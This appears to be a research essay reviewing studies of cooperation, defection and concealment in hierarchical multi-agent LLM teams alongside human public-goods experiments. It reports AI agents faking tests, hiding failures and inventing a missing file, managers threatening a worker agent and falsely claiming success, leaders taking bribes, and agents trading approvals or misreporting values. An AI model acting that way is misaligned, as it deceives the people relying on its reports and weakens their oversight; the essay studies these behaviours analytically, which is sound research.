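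In another experiment, a fixed manager running one model supervised four workers running another. Qwen workers cooperated 91% of the time under GPT-4o, 92.5% under Claude and 95% under Grok, but only 56% to 76% under another Qwen. Claude workers cooperated fully under a Qwen manager but contributed only 10 tokens each, compared with nearly 20 under Grok. Seyedin and colleagues conclude from these results that the workers' model matters more than the manager's. But the manager's model seems to matter a good deal too, at least for Qwen workers.

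None of these managers spent any tokens on punishment or rewards, even though Qwen workers sometimes contributed nothing. The threat may have been enough, or the manager's messages may have reduced defection, in which case a respected colleague with no special powers might have done just as well. Seyedin and colleagues gave every manager the power to punish, to reward or both, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

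### Punishing in the open

Seyedin and colleagues also varied who could see the punishments. When every agent could see whom the manager had punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none of their promises. When an agent that lost tokens was not told who had taken them or why, the three models broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises, respectively. Qwen broke about 21% in both conditions. The increases are small. Only the manager had the power to punish, so an agent could have guessed who had taken its tokens, but it was not given the reason.

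If the effect is real, an orchestrator should give reasons when it punishes a worker. If it stops giving B database work without explaining why, the other workers learn nothing from the punishment, and neither does B if its instance has already stopped running.

### Managers that fine too little, or take payment

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, in a game resembling one from research on people. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) reported that centralized sanctions from a legitimate authority promote cooperation among people. In the models' game, five players got 10 points a round for 15 rounds, and a fixed leader saw everyone's contributions and could fine the other four. When nobody could pay the leader and past conduct stayed private, members contributed between 2.1 and 7.5 points on average, depending on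 the model and the leader's instructions. A leader who can fine members clearly doesn't guarantee full cooperation, but every group had a leader, so the study doesn't show how much members would have contributed without one.

The size of the fines may explain why. A member that keeps all 10 points instead of contributing them gains 7, 5 or 3 points, depending on the return from the common pot. In games that allowed payments, GPT leaders told only to maximize their own earnings fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if they had offered no payment, which is enough to cancel the gain. Leaders told to maximize the group's earnings as well as their own fined them 2.1 points, and leaders told to put the group first fined them 2.3, both too little at any of the three rates of return. Members contributed 6.3 points under the selfish leaders, 4.6 under those with both goals, and 5.3 under those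 that put the group first. Fined points leave the game, so a leader trying to raise the group's total has a reason to fine less, even though this leads to more free riding. Orchestrators trying to make the whole job succeed might also penalize defection too lightly.

The selfish leaders were instead vulnerable to bribes. Members could offer the leader points with a private note attached, and free riders that did so paid an average fine of 1.8 points instead of 7.7. In groups where one member was scripted to contribute nothing and offer the leader one point each round, the offer cut the average fine under a selfish leader from 6.5 to 1.2. The offer and the fine together came to about 2.2 points, while free riding was worth 3 to 7. GPT leaders were lenient toward members that paid them even when their instructions put the group first. Claude Haiku members hardly ever offered payments, but when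 payments were possible, selfish Haiku leaders raised their fines and the group's earnings still fell.

Allowing payments did more harm in the GPT groups when the payments were public. Under selfish leaders, it lowered members' contributions by 39.3% with public records, compared with 16.5% with private ones. Offers to those leaders also quadrupled when records were public, probably because members could see that paying worked. Open punishment may keep agents honest when the manager is fair, but it can also show them that the manager can be bribed.

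The manager's position also attracted deals in the Hierarchical Game. When the job paid a salary of 5 tokens, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began making private offers to voters. Claude and Qwen already made such offers and now made more, while GPT-4o made none. Some of these deals look harmless, such as Qwen offering to contribute 10 tokens if the other agent does the same. The agents kept only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace.

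### Leaders without the power to punish

A privileged position can do harm if it comes with the chance to take more. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents drew from a shared pool that doubled after each round, up to its original size. In some games, one agent was a "boss" that chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. The boss had the same limit as the others, yet the share of games in which the pool survived fell by an average of 53% across six models. With a "king" that could take everything left, it fell by 77%. GPT-4o preserved the pool in every game with a boss or a king. GPT-5 did so with a boss but never with a king. Neither the boss nor the king could punish anyone, so their extra information was useful mainly for exploiting the others.

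Yet leaders with no power to punish can help if they have the right aims. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) also used a shared resource. Their leaders saw every agent's harvest, proposed a policy and led the discussion. Teams with elected leaders scored 55.4% higher on a measure of the group's total harvest than teams with no leader. The effect of a fixed, appointed leader depended on its instructions. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, the resource lasted an average of 1.9 cycles out of 6 with no leader. It lasted 5.8 cycles when the appointed leader was told to value the group's reward alongside its own, and 1.1 when the leader was told to outdo the others. Under elected leaders, it lasted an average of 4.5 cycles.

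This is encouraging for assignment, because developers write the orchestrator's instructions and don't need an election to find a well-meaning orchestrator. It also means that a badly instructed orchestrator can be worse than none.

Naming a leader may change very little. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on swarms of agents that had 12 hours to build a playable text-based fantasy game. Some swarms were told only to form teams and work together, and others were given a list of teams to form. In a third version, the prompt made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad in all three versions. The choice of model mattered more, since newer models coordinated differently from older ones. But the agents' difficulty was in fitting their code together. Anthropic planted no cheats and doesn't describe the CEO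 having any power to punish, so the result is evidence about coordination and very little evidence about defection.

### Surviving a bad worker

Hierarchies might also limit the damage a bad worker does. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, planted one faulty agent in each of six systems built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages. Hierarchical systems lost 5.5% of their performance, compared with 10.5% for flat systems, in which all agents talk to each other, and 23.7% for chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next.

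This result is about tolerating errors. The faulty agent was told to make mistakes, or someone else made them for it, so no threat could have changed its behaviour. A team could be very good at tolerating errors and very bad at deterring them, or the reverse. If B fakes tests, deterrence reduces the number of fakes it submits, while tolerance reduces the number that reach the online shop.

Even the result on tolerance may not be about hierarchy. Huang and colleagues tested only two systems of each kind, and they attributed the advantage to a top-level agent that saw several versions of the same answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, similarly found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked their work. But Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, got the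 opposite ranking when they dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between agents. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks and hierarchical teams completed 3.2%, mainly because the agent making the final check in the flat teams had another way to get the evidence it needed.

Both rankings make sense if a second source of information is what protects a team. A manager that receives two independent versions of the order code can catch B's mistakes, but one whose only information about the code comes from B is no better off than A.

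### Making defection impossible

An orchestrator that can block defection does not need to rely on deterrence. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated town of Grok agents that could steal, punch each other and burn down buildings. When the software blocked these actions, no crimes occurred in 18 runs, despite 341 attempts. When agents could instead report crimes and have the offender sanctioned, the sanctions had no visible effect on the offenders. In one study, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

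Most of those sanctions, 54 out of 57, went to a single agent whose prompt encouraged it to offend, so this was a hard case for deterrence. All three researchers also helped design the system that did the blocking, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data. Still, blocking has an advantage for AI agents because it works even on an instance that will stop running before any punishment could affect it. In the online shop, the orchestrator could deny B permission to edit the tests, and B then couldn't rewrite a test to make its code pass, whether or not it expected to be punished. B could still write code that handles only the cases the test checks, which is much harder to forbid in advance.

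Blocking also depends on who controls the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them host the system. There were no crimes while the host was honest. When the host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, but it upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. A cheating rival host is less of a risk for a company that runs its whole team, but the company's orchestrator may still have a reason to overlook B's faked test if the fake helps the orchestrator pass its own test.

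## The case that hierarchy hides misbehavior

An orchestrator that overlooks B's faked test will probably report to its user that the job went well. The user hears of no cheating, just as they would if a strict orchestrator had prevented it. People who think hierarchy mostly hides misbehavior expect this to be common.

An orchestrator can't watch all the work, so it relies on reports, mostly from the agents that did it. It also judges the agents by those reports, so an agent that admits a failure may lose its next assignment when it could have kept it by claiming success. An agent that can't leave a bad partner has a further reason to keep quiet, because it shares the blame for whatever the two of them deliver. If A reports that B faked the test, the orchestrator learns that neither the order code nor A's billing code works.

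Suppose A loses 4 points in delay and shared blame if it reports B, and 10 points if it says nothing and somebody discovers the fake later. A does better by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 40%. The orchestrator can change this by checking more of the work, or by not blaming an agent that reports. If A loses nothing by reporting, it should report B even when discovery is very unlikely.

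Taking away workers' option to leave a partner also removes a source of information. If four workers in a row leave B, the orchestrator has good reason to examine B's code, even if none of them explained why they left. An orchestrator that refuses requests to leave could keep this information by recording them, but only if it lets workers make such requests.

### Why people keep quiet

The argument comes from research on human organizations. Psychologists call people's general reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect", and hierarchy seems to strengthen it. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews several studies in which subordinates played down negative information when they reported to superiors. People seem most likely to do this when they hope for promotion and don't trust their boss, although the evidence is inconsistent.

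Milliken and her colleagues interviewed 40 employees, and 34 of them had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a boss. The most common subject, mentioned by 37.5% of the 40, was the performance or competence of a colleague or boss. One consultant described a coworker who went to the opera for about three hours one day. The team could see that this coworker wasn't doing the work, but also knew that the coworker was the boss's favorite. The most common reason for silence was fear of being seen negatively and damaging relationships as a result.

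This is quite close to A's situation with B, but it is weak evidence that hierarchy causes the silence. The interviewees were part-time MBA students at one university, and all had bosses. People also hesitate to criticize a colleague to other colleagues, and the interviews can't show how much a boss adds to that reluctance.

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argue that silence can spread until most people in an organization withhold what they know about problems. In a shorter version, *Sounds of Silence*, they blame this largely on managers, who fear negative feedback and tend to believe that workers are selfish, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers don't ask for criticism and react badly when they get it, so workers conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Managers may then mistake the silence for consensus.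 Morrison and Milliken expect the problem to be worse where decisions are centralized and the hierarchy has many levels.

Some of these causes probably don't apply to AI agents. A worker that stops running when its job ends has no promotion to lose, and an orchestrator may not feel embarrassment. Futility applies more easily. If the orchestrator has no other database agent, A gains nothing by complaining about B and uses up turns it could spend on its own task. Training may also give an agent a motive that its situation doesn't, because a model rewarded for reporting success may hide failures even when reporting them would help the orchestrator.

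### Buying a supervisor's silence

An orchestrator that distrusts B's reports could appoint a reviewer, but the economist Jean Tirole showed how this can fail. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1986, describes an organization with three levels. An agent does the work, a principal at the top pays for it, and a supervisor between them sees the work better than the principal can.

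In Tirole's example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faulty pieces to the principal, who can't base payment on the true quality. If the engineer and the worker can't make private deals, the principal only has to pay the engineer a flat wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the principal can base the worker's pay on an honest report.

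Private deals between the worker and the engineer defeat this arrangement. Suppose (the numbers are not Tirole's) that the principal pays the worker 100, but only 70 if the engineer reports a bad batch. If the batch is bad, the worker can offer the engineer 10 to report that it is good. The worker then ends up with 90 instead of 70, the engineer gets 10 on top of the flat wage, and the principal pays 30 too much. Both gain from any side payment between 0 and 30, so the engineer will always report that the batch is good. The worker then has no reason to be careful, and the principal might as well not employ the engineer. Tirole reaches the same conclusion, but notes that a supervisor can still be useful if the principal observes something else that depends on quality.

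The principal could pay the engineer 30 for every bad batch reported, so that the worker can't profitably outbid the reward. But this would use up everything the principal saves on the worker's pay, and the engineer could now earn 30 by calling a good batch bad. The principal could instead cut the deduction from 30 to 5, which leaves less money for a bribe but gives the worker less reason to take care. Tirole thinks this helps explain why organizations limit the rewards that supervisors can influence and rely so much on impersonal rules.

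The side payment can be a favor instead of money. Tirole mentions workers who reward a lenient foreman by not striking or complaining. AI agents could trade approvals: agent A passes agent B's faked test, and B later passes A's code. This works only if the two expect to meet again, so Tirole expects long relationships to make collusion easier. An orchestrator that keeps the same worker and reviewer together for many jobs gives them time to return favors.

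### Workers that hide their failures

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents hide failures from the person who gave them a task. They wrote 200 tasks and arranged for something to go wrong in each. They counted it as "upward deception" when an agent's final report made the task look more successful than its record of actions did, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agents hid the problem, averaged over 11 models.

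| What went wrong | Average share hidden | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading the file were broken | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file lacked the necessary information | 76% | 55% and 90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was in the same folder | 54% | 2.5% and 90% |
| The agent had no tool to download the file | 72% | 30% and 97.5% |
| The file did not exist online | about 60% | 0% and 82.5% |

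In the third case, the agents answered from the wrong file without admitting it. When the file did not exist, they invented one, saved it and passed it off as the real one in about 45% of tasks. B did something very similar with the test.

These results suggest that a manager that depends on workers' own reports may catch too few free riders to deter them. In the Hierarchical Game, the manager had to catch a lone free rider at least 45% of the time to deter it. When the reading tools were broken, agents admitted the problem only 37.5% of the time, even though nobody had threatened to punish them for admitting it. This comparison is rough because the two settings are very different.

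The results are much weaker evidence that having a superior causes agents to hide failures. Every agent in the experiment answered to a user, so there was no comparison with agents that answered to nobody. The explanations Guo and colleagues suggest also have little to do with hierarchy. They propose that training favors answers that look complete, and that an agent can easily treat a broken tool as a minor problem because it produces only a short error message.

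Guo and colleagues then varied the instructions for DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. When the researchers stopped requiring answers in a fixed format, agents hid the problem 22.5 to 40 percentage points less often. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced hiding by 33 to 48 points, although they still hid between a quarter and half of the problems. An orchestrator can make both changes without changing who works with whom.

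A more direct test of whether agents lie when a manager judges them by their reports gave the opposite result. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a trading firm in which two traders reported their positions to a manager who couldn't see the real ones. In one version, a fixed rule set the traders' budgets according to what they had really done, so a false report gained them nothing. In the other, the manager divided the money based on their reports. Traders misreported 23 times in 1,200 decisions when lying couldn't help them and 4 times in 1,200 when it might have increased their budgets.

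All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an old model, and the researchers did not establish that lying would have earned a trader more money. Still, the agents had the opportunity and a possible motive to deceive a manager, and they almost never did. They may have behaved differently from the agents that Guo and colleagues tested because a trader could always report honestly without failing at its task.

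### Managers that threaten and misreport

A manager usually reports to someone too. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, a 2026 study by the research group Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), tested how managers behave when a worker refuses a task. The tested model needs a simple piece of office work that only another agent, Atlas, can do, but Atlas politely refuses every time. The tested model can put more pressure on Atlas, report that the task is complete or, in most versions, report that it has failed. CaML rated the pressure on a nine-step scale, from rephrasing the request to threatening Atlas's existence.

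The results differed sharply by developer. In the basic version, where the tested model was a coordinator with no authority over Atlas, models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Two Claude models did so in 1 of 60 conversations. In a separate comparison, authority made the threats more common. With the scale hidden from the models, the four non-Anthropic models threatened Atlas in 109 of 240 conversations as coordinators and in 166 of 240 as managers.

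This is some of the better evidence that a hierarchical role itself changes how agents behave, but part of the change may come from the models recognizing a test. DeepSeek's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager and 4 of 30 as a coordinator, and it often made threats in those conversations. The study also can't show whether a threatened worker would fake its work or keep quiet about a partner, because Atlas refused whatever happened.

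Only Grok and Gemini lied about the result. When they had no way to report failure, each claimed success in at least 20 of 30 conversations. Given that option, Grok never lied and Gemini lied once. Gemini also lied less when failure had no consequences for it. With no way to report failure but no threat of losing the account either, it claimed success in only 5 of 30 conversations, while Grok lied about as often as before. Gemini's behavior fits the idea that agents hide failures when somebody will hold the failure against them. (Seyedin and colleagues similarly interpret the small rise in broken promises under anonymous punishment as a shift toward deception.)

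Morrison and Milliken recommend that companies reward employees who bring bad news and let them report it anonymously. For AI agents, a form with a box for "task failed" may have much the same effect. The form would help less with A's problem, because A would be reporting B's failure rather than its own. Models also differ a lot in how often they report a teammate's misbehavior. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), Claude models mentioned a teammate's cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, and other models in no more than 20%.

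A manager can also be misleading without lying. In the trading firm, a founder sent the manager instructions with varying amounts of pressure. When the instructions attached consequences to performance, the manager divided its pot of 2.0 units less evenly, and the average gap between the two traders rose from 0.55 to 0.85. Yet only 0.3% of its messages to traders contained an explicit threat to take money away, so anyone who searched the messages for threats would have missed the change. But most of the increase came from one level of pressure, and without that level it falls from 0.30 to 0.18. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the manager tried to conceal anything.

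### Obeying a superior

A manager may need a worker's help to hide something. For example, the orchestrator could ask A to approve the faked test. Whether this succeeds depends on how readily agents obey those above them.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave agents unequal roles, such as manager and employee or principal and teacher. One agent then made a request that a model should refuse. Across six models, the other agent complied 5.2% to 8.1% of the time when the requester had lower status and 7.4% to 11.5% when the requester had higher status. Each model complied more often with a superior, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. Higher-status agents were also better at persuading others, by 1.6 to 6.4 points.

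These effects are small, and they were generally smaller in the larger models of each family. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters complied 3.3 points more often with a superior, while one with 24 billion showed essentially no difference. Instructions also helped. GPT-5 obeyed almost no harmful requests from anyone when its prompt described this kind of obedience and asked the model to avoid it.

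The study's obedience test also included no conversations between equals, so it can't show whether a hierarchy produces more harmful compliance than a flat team. The requests came from a standard list of unsafe prompts, some as mild as asking for a dirty joke, and covering up a colleague's cheating is a rather different request. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* quotes Vijjini's explanation that the models are copying the dynamics of real human conversations. If that is right, they may also have learned people's reluctance to report bad news, but the experiment didn't test this.

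Pressure from above can have much larger effects on misbehavior itself. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 210 office tasks and varied how their supervisor, peers and memories encouraged them to behave. A bad supervisor demanded immediate progress and asked the worker to skip approvals or disclose restricted material. Bad peers treated such shortcuts as normal, and bad memories contained grudges or earlier cases of acting first and asking later. Agents disclosed information without authorization in 16.5% of cases with none of these influences, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three.

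The supervisor in this study played the human user, and the researchers varied how it behaved, not whether the worker had one. Their results suggest that a bad supervisor can increase actual misbehavior, which is worse than only hiding it. Both can also happen at once. If the orchestrator told A to skip a check, A's report to the orchestrator won't alert anyone else to the problem.

### Orchestrators that workers can't see

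In many systems, workers don't know that they have an orchestrator. Hiroki Fukui's *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* tested whether this matters in 365 runs of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each. Some groups had an open leader that circulated summaries under its own name. Others had a hidden orchestrator, whose edits reached the workers as notices that team policy had changed. The rest had no leader.

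In 180 of the runs, the agents discussed how to respond to an automated building system that made increasingly abusive demands on residents. Fukui scored each group for "dissociation", meaning a gap between private thought and public behavior:

score = z(private monologue) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

The first term is the share of an agent's actions that consisted of private monologue, and the other two count keywords. z converts each term to standard deviations above or below the average. Among groups with long ethical instructions, those with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher than those with a visible leader (g = 0.975, 95% confidence interval 0.481 to 1.548). Groups with a visible leader scored slightly lower than groups with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So even if a high score is a bad sign, the experiment supports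 making orchestrators visible but doesn't suggest that hierarchy itself does harm.

It isn't clear that a high score is a bad sign, partly because protective language raises it. The hidden orchestrator was also told in its prompt that members couldn't directly see its statements, which is an obvious reason to talk less in public and more in private. Judging by the averages for each role, the orchestrator accounts for about half of the increase in private monologue. The workers' share of private monologue also rose, from 5.4% under a visible leader to 11.2% under a hidden one, which the orchestrator's prompt can't directly explain.

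The other 185 runs were code reviews. In 125 of them, Fukui planted three errors in a software specification: a contradiction, a security hole and a hidden opt-out from surveillance. Every group found at least one error, whatever its structure. Fukui concludes that tests of agents' output can miss serious internal problems.

But unchanged output doesn't show that anybody hid misbehavior. The agents had not made the errors and had no cheating partner to protect, so they had no misconduct to conceal. The dissociation scores and the error detection also come from different tasks. The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because keywords determined what counted as finding an error. All 60 reviews of specifications without planted errors also contained at least one of these keywords, though fewer on average.

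The main results come from a single model. Fukui registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before analyzing the data, but after collecting the discussions and while the code reviews were still running. A replication should register earlier and include something the agents might have a reason to hide.

### What a manager adds

Agents also mislead each other when nobody is in charge, so the case against hierarchy depends on evidence that a manager makes this worse. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent told a partner with no authority over it how valuable several targets were, and the partner then chose first. The agent distorted the values in every run, with an average misreporting rate of 56.2%. It usually changed them by only one point, which was enough to steer its partner away from the best targets.

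An experiment in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* suggests that dividing work may matter more than authority. Five agents with different jobs at a simulated company handled a customer's outage. Each described the problem in terms of its own job, and the others built on those descriptions until the company's records no longer mentioned the real cause. The records also wrongly stopped the clock that determined whether the customer was owed a credit. All five later received decisive evidence of what had happened, but none corrected the records.

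Pressure from the company's leadership made no apparent difference. A single agent doing the whole job kept the records accurate. This is only one scenario, and the experimenter found it after several others in which the agents behaved well. But it shows how a team without a manager can hide a failure from its user, possibly without any agent trying to.

Hierarchy could still hide more misbehavior without making any agent less honest. Suppose every agent that learns of a problem passes it up 80% of the time. The user hears about 80% of problems if workers report directly, 64% if they report through one orchestrator, and 51% if they report through two. Tirole also expects each extra layer of supervision to lose some information, even when nobody colludes. But the user would learn more from an orchestrator that reruns B's tests and reports everything it finds than from B's own reports. The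 effect of an extra layer therefore depends on whether it checks the work or only summarizes it.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes a design that could separate these effects. It compares flat and hierarchical teams with the same five roles, prompts, tools and models, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the manager's authority. The study measured team performance, but researchers could test for concealment by adding a worker known to fake tests to both kinds of team and counting how many of the faked tests the final reports disclose.

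## Does choosing matter, or only who ends up with whom?

Partner choice can raise cooperation in two ways. It can sort cooperators together, and it can give people an incentive to behave better, because they want to be chosen or kept. If most of the gain comes from sorting, an orchestrator with good records can group the workers itself, without giving them a choice. If most of it comes from the incentive, good records aren't enough, because workers also have to lose something by defecting.

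There is almost no evidence on this from teams of AI agents, but decades of economics experiments on people help separate the effect of choosing a partner from the effect of who ends up with whom.

### Refusing in advance and leaving afterwards

Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, had pairs of students play a public goods game once. Each student had 20 tokens. A student got 3 points for each token they kept, and both students got 2 points for each token either of them contributed. Each student got 80 points if both contributed everything and 60 if both contributed nothing.

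Some pairs had to play. In other pairs, each student could first choose between playing and taking 61 points, without knowing anything about their partner. In a third version, the students saw each other's contributions, and either could then cancel the game, which gave both 61 points.

Students contributed 22% of their tokens when they had to play, 22% when they could refuse in advance and 47% when they could cancel. The share contributing nothing was 43% when they had to play and 25% when they could cancel. Being able to refuse in advance didn't raise contributions because cooperators were no more likely to enter the game than free riders. When Nosenzo and Tufano raised the payment for staying out to 70 points, half the students stayed out, but those who played still contributed 22%.

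The option to cancel deters free riding. If a student contributes all 20 tokens and the partner contributes none, the student gets 40 points and the partner gets 100, but if the student cancels, both get 61. A selfish student would still accept a partner who gave much less. If the partner contributes 11 tokens, the student who gave 20 gets 62 points and has no selfish reason to cancel. In theory, two selfish players would contribute no more than two or three tokens each. The students gave more than nine on average, and those who canceled did so mainly to retaliate against free riders.

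The increase may have come partly from students having little to fear from contributing when they could cancel. The option to cancel was also more powerful than the option to leave usually is. In the online shop, A would have to be able to inspect B's order code and call off the job before either had lost anything. Normally, A discovers the fake after building on it, and leaving then doesn't undo the damage.

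The experiment is also a weak test of sorting, because the students who refused to play were refusing a stranger. An orchestrator that knew about B's faked test could sort workers much more accurately.

### The threat of expulsion

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) had groups of 16 students play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each student got 10 experimental dollars a round, and every dollar contributed paid each group member 0.20. Without expulsion, contributions started at 67% of the maximum and fell to 8%.

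In the other version, everyone saw what the others had contributed and could vote to expel them. If at least half the group voted against a member, that member spent the remaining rounds in a second group. Students there got only 5 dollars a round, and most soon contributed nothing. Each person who voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 experimental cents.

The threat of expulsion was severe. When all 16 members contribute everything, each earns 32 dollars a round. A lone free rider earns 40, and an expelled member earns about 5. One round of expulsion costs a member about 27 dollars, more than the extra 24 dollars gained from three rounds of free riding.

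Contributions rose to nearly 100%, and expelling free riders can explain only part of this. Of the 52 students who played both versions and were never expelled, 51 contributed more when expulsion was possible, and the other contributed everything in both. Groups that began with the expulsion version contributed 87% in the first round, before anyone could be expelled. When these groups played the same version again, they expelled an average of only 1.25 members but reached 100% in rounds ten to thirteen.

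Contributions dropped sharply in the last round, which had no vote after it, even though the groups had already removed their worst members. If sorting had produced the cooperation, the remaining members should have kept contributing. Cinyabuguma and colleagues think the constant threat of removal had kept them from learning to trust each other.

Expulsion by vote is closer to dismissal than to partner choice, because no individual can leave or refuse anyone. An orchestrator could hold the same power. A threat of removal doesn't need a vote. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) used a rule that eliminated the lowest-earning groups, and it also produced very high contributions.

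There is some reason not to give workers the vote. *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc, 2019) reviews several other experiments on exclusion. In one by Masclet, people excluded others partly to punish unfairness and partly because they expected it to change behavior. In another, by Maier-Rigaud and colleagues, groups of six contributed 80% to 85% when they could expel members, but free riders sometimes voted against the top contributors. B could likewise vote to remove A for checking its tests too carefully.

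### When a lost partner is easy to replace

The threat of losing a partner can also have very little effect. Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022) studied this threat in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, with 1,039 people in the United States and Japan. One player received 100 points and could send some to a partner. The points sent tripled, and the partner decided how many to return. The sender could then pay to deduct points from the partner. Everyone played both roles, against a computer program that they believed was a person.

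Half the participants knew from the start that they or their partner could switch to somebody new after two rounds, while the other half knew they would keep the same partner. The option to switch had no significant overall effect on how much people returned or how much they paid to punish. Americans returned 42% of the tripled points when partners were fixed and 40% when switching was possible.

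About 38% of participants who could switch partners did so, and a defection by the partner more than quadrupled the odds of switching. The threat of being left was therefore real, but it didn't improve behavior. A likely reason is that participants who lost a partner would get another who knew nothing about them. Arai and colleagues also only asked people to imagine that the points were worth money, whereas an expelled student in the expulsion experiment lost most of their income.

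Beliefs about life outside the experiment predicted behavior better. People who thought that others around them could easily form new relationships returned more and punished less, although among Americans the link with returns appeared only when switching was possible. This is a correlation, so other differences between people could explain it. If it reflects long experience, warning a worker agent in its prompt that teammates may refuse to work with it could have as little effect as the sentence in the experiment's instructions. Training would then be a more promising way to teach an agent that partners can leave.

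### Sorting by past conduct

To test sorting alone, an experimenter can group people by their past contributions without letting anyone choose. In *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, Gächter and Thöni (2005) first had students play a public goods game once, in groups of three. The students didn't know that their contributions would affect anything later, so they had no reason to contribute more just to look cooperative. Gächter and Thöni then grouped the three highest contributors in each session, then the next three, and so on. They told the students how the groups were formed, then had them play ten more rounds.

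Sorted groups contributed an average of 13.9 tokens out of 20, compared with 9.5 in random groups. The top third of sorted groups averaged 18.4, while the most cooperative third of random groups averaged 14.1. The median contribution in the top sorted groups was still the full 20 tokens in the last round, so contributions didn't collapse at the end as they did in the groups under threat of expulsion.

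The groups of free riders also contributed more than expected. Judging by the averages, they gave about 8 tokens, compared with about 5 in the least cooperative random groups, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. They may have realized that there were no cooperators left to exploit. Their cooperation was strategic and disappeared in the final round.

These students knew about the sorting, and that knowledge may itself have helped. Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and colleagues (2004), in *Disposition, History and Contributions in Public Goods Experiments*, also found that cooperators invested more when a mechanism grouped people by contribution than when it grouped them randomly. Gächter and Thöni cite an earlier version of this paper as a sign that sorting can help even when people don't know about it.

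*Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success in human groups* (Junikka, Molleman and colleagues, 2017) directly tested, with 240 people, whether knowing that groups are sorted matters. Participants played ten rounds in groups of four that changed every round, then fifteen rounds in fixed groups, some random and others sorted by earlier contributions. Only half of the sorted groups knew they were sorted, and knowing made no significant difference.

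More surprisingly, sorting didn't raise the average contribution. The most cooperative people contributed somewhat more than they would have in random groups, and the least cooperative contributed less. Sorting mainly changed who benefited. People who had contributed more in the first stage later earned more in sorted groups, but not in random ones.

The two experiments may have produced different results because they measured cooperativeness differently. Gächter and Thöni used a single decision, while Junikka and colleagues averaged ten rounds. A cooperative person who kept meeting free riders in those rounds might have stopped contributing, which would have lowered their average. Guido and colleagues also report that sorting on one decision seems to separate cooperators from free riders better than sorting on repeated play. A worker's record has the same weakness as the ten-round average.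 If A starts cutting corners after three jobs with B, a free rider, the orchestrator may record A as a bad worker and pair it with B again.

Sorting workers into pairs can help an orchestrator even when it changes nobody's behavior. Suppose ten workers are split into five pairs, each with one job, and two of the workers always fake their tests. If each faker has an honest partner, two of the five jobs contain faked work. If the fakers are paired together, only one job does, although they may cover for each other.

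But grouping the fakers together can make them contribute less. When Gächter and Thöni let players pay to punish each other, the sorted groups of free riders contributed 8.8 tokens, while the least cooperative third of random groups contributed 14.1. Free riders seem to respond less to punishment when it comes from other free riders. *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* describes a similar problem, in which those left behind when cooperators escape have fewer chances to learn to cooperate. An orchestrator that can dismiss its worst workers avoids this problem, but one that must use them all may do better to spread them out under close supervision.

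### Does it matter who does the sorting?

Across the 62 papers in their survey, Guido and colleagues found no difference in cooperation between studies in which people sorted themselves and studies in which the experimenter sorted them. Cooperators were also no more likely to end up together when people sorted themselves. *Endogenous Group Formation and its impact on Cooperation and Surplus Allocation* (Di Guida, Han and colleagues, 2021) similarly found no average difference in cooperation between self-formed and random groups.

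This is probably the best evidence that only who ends up with whom matters. But the studies in the survey differ in many other ways, and those differences could hide a real effect of choice.

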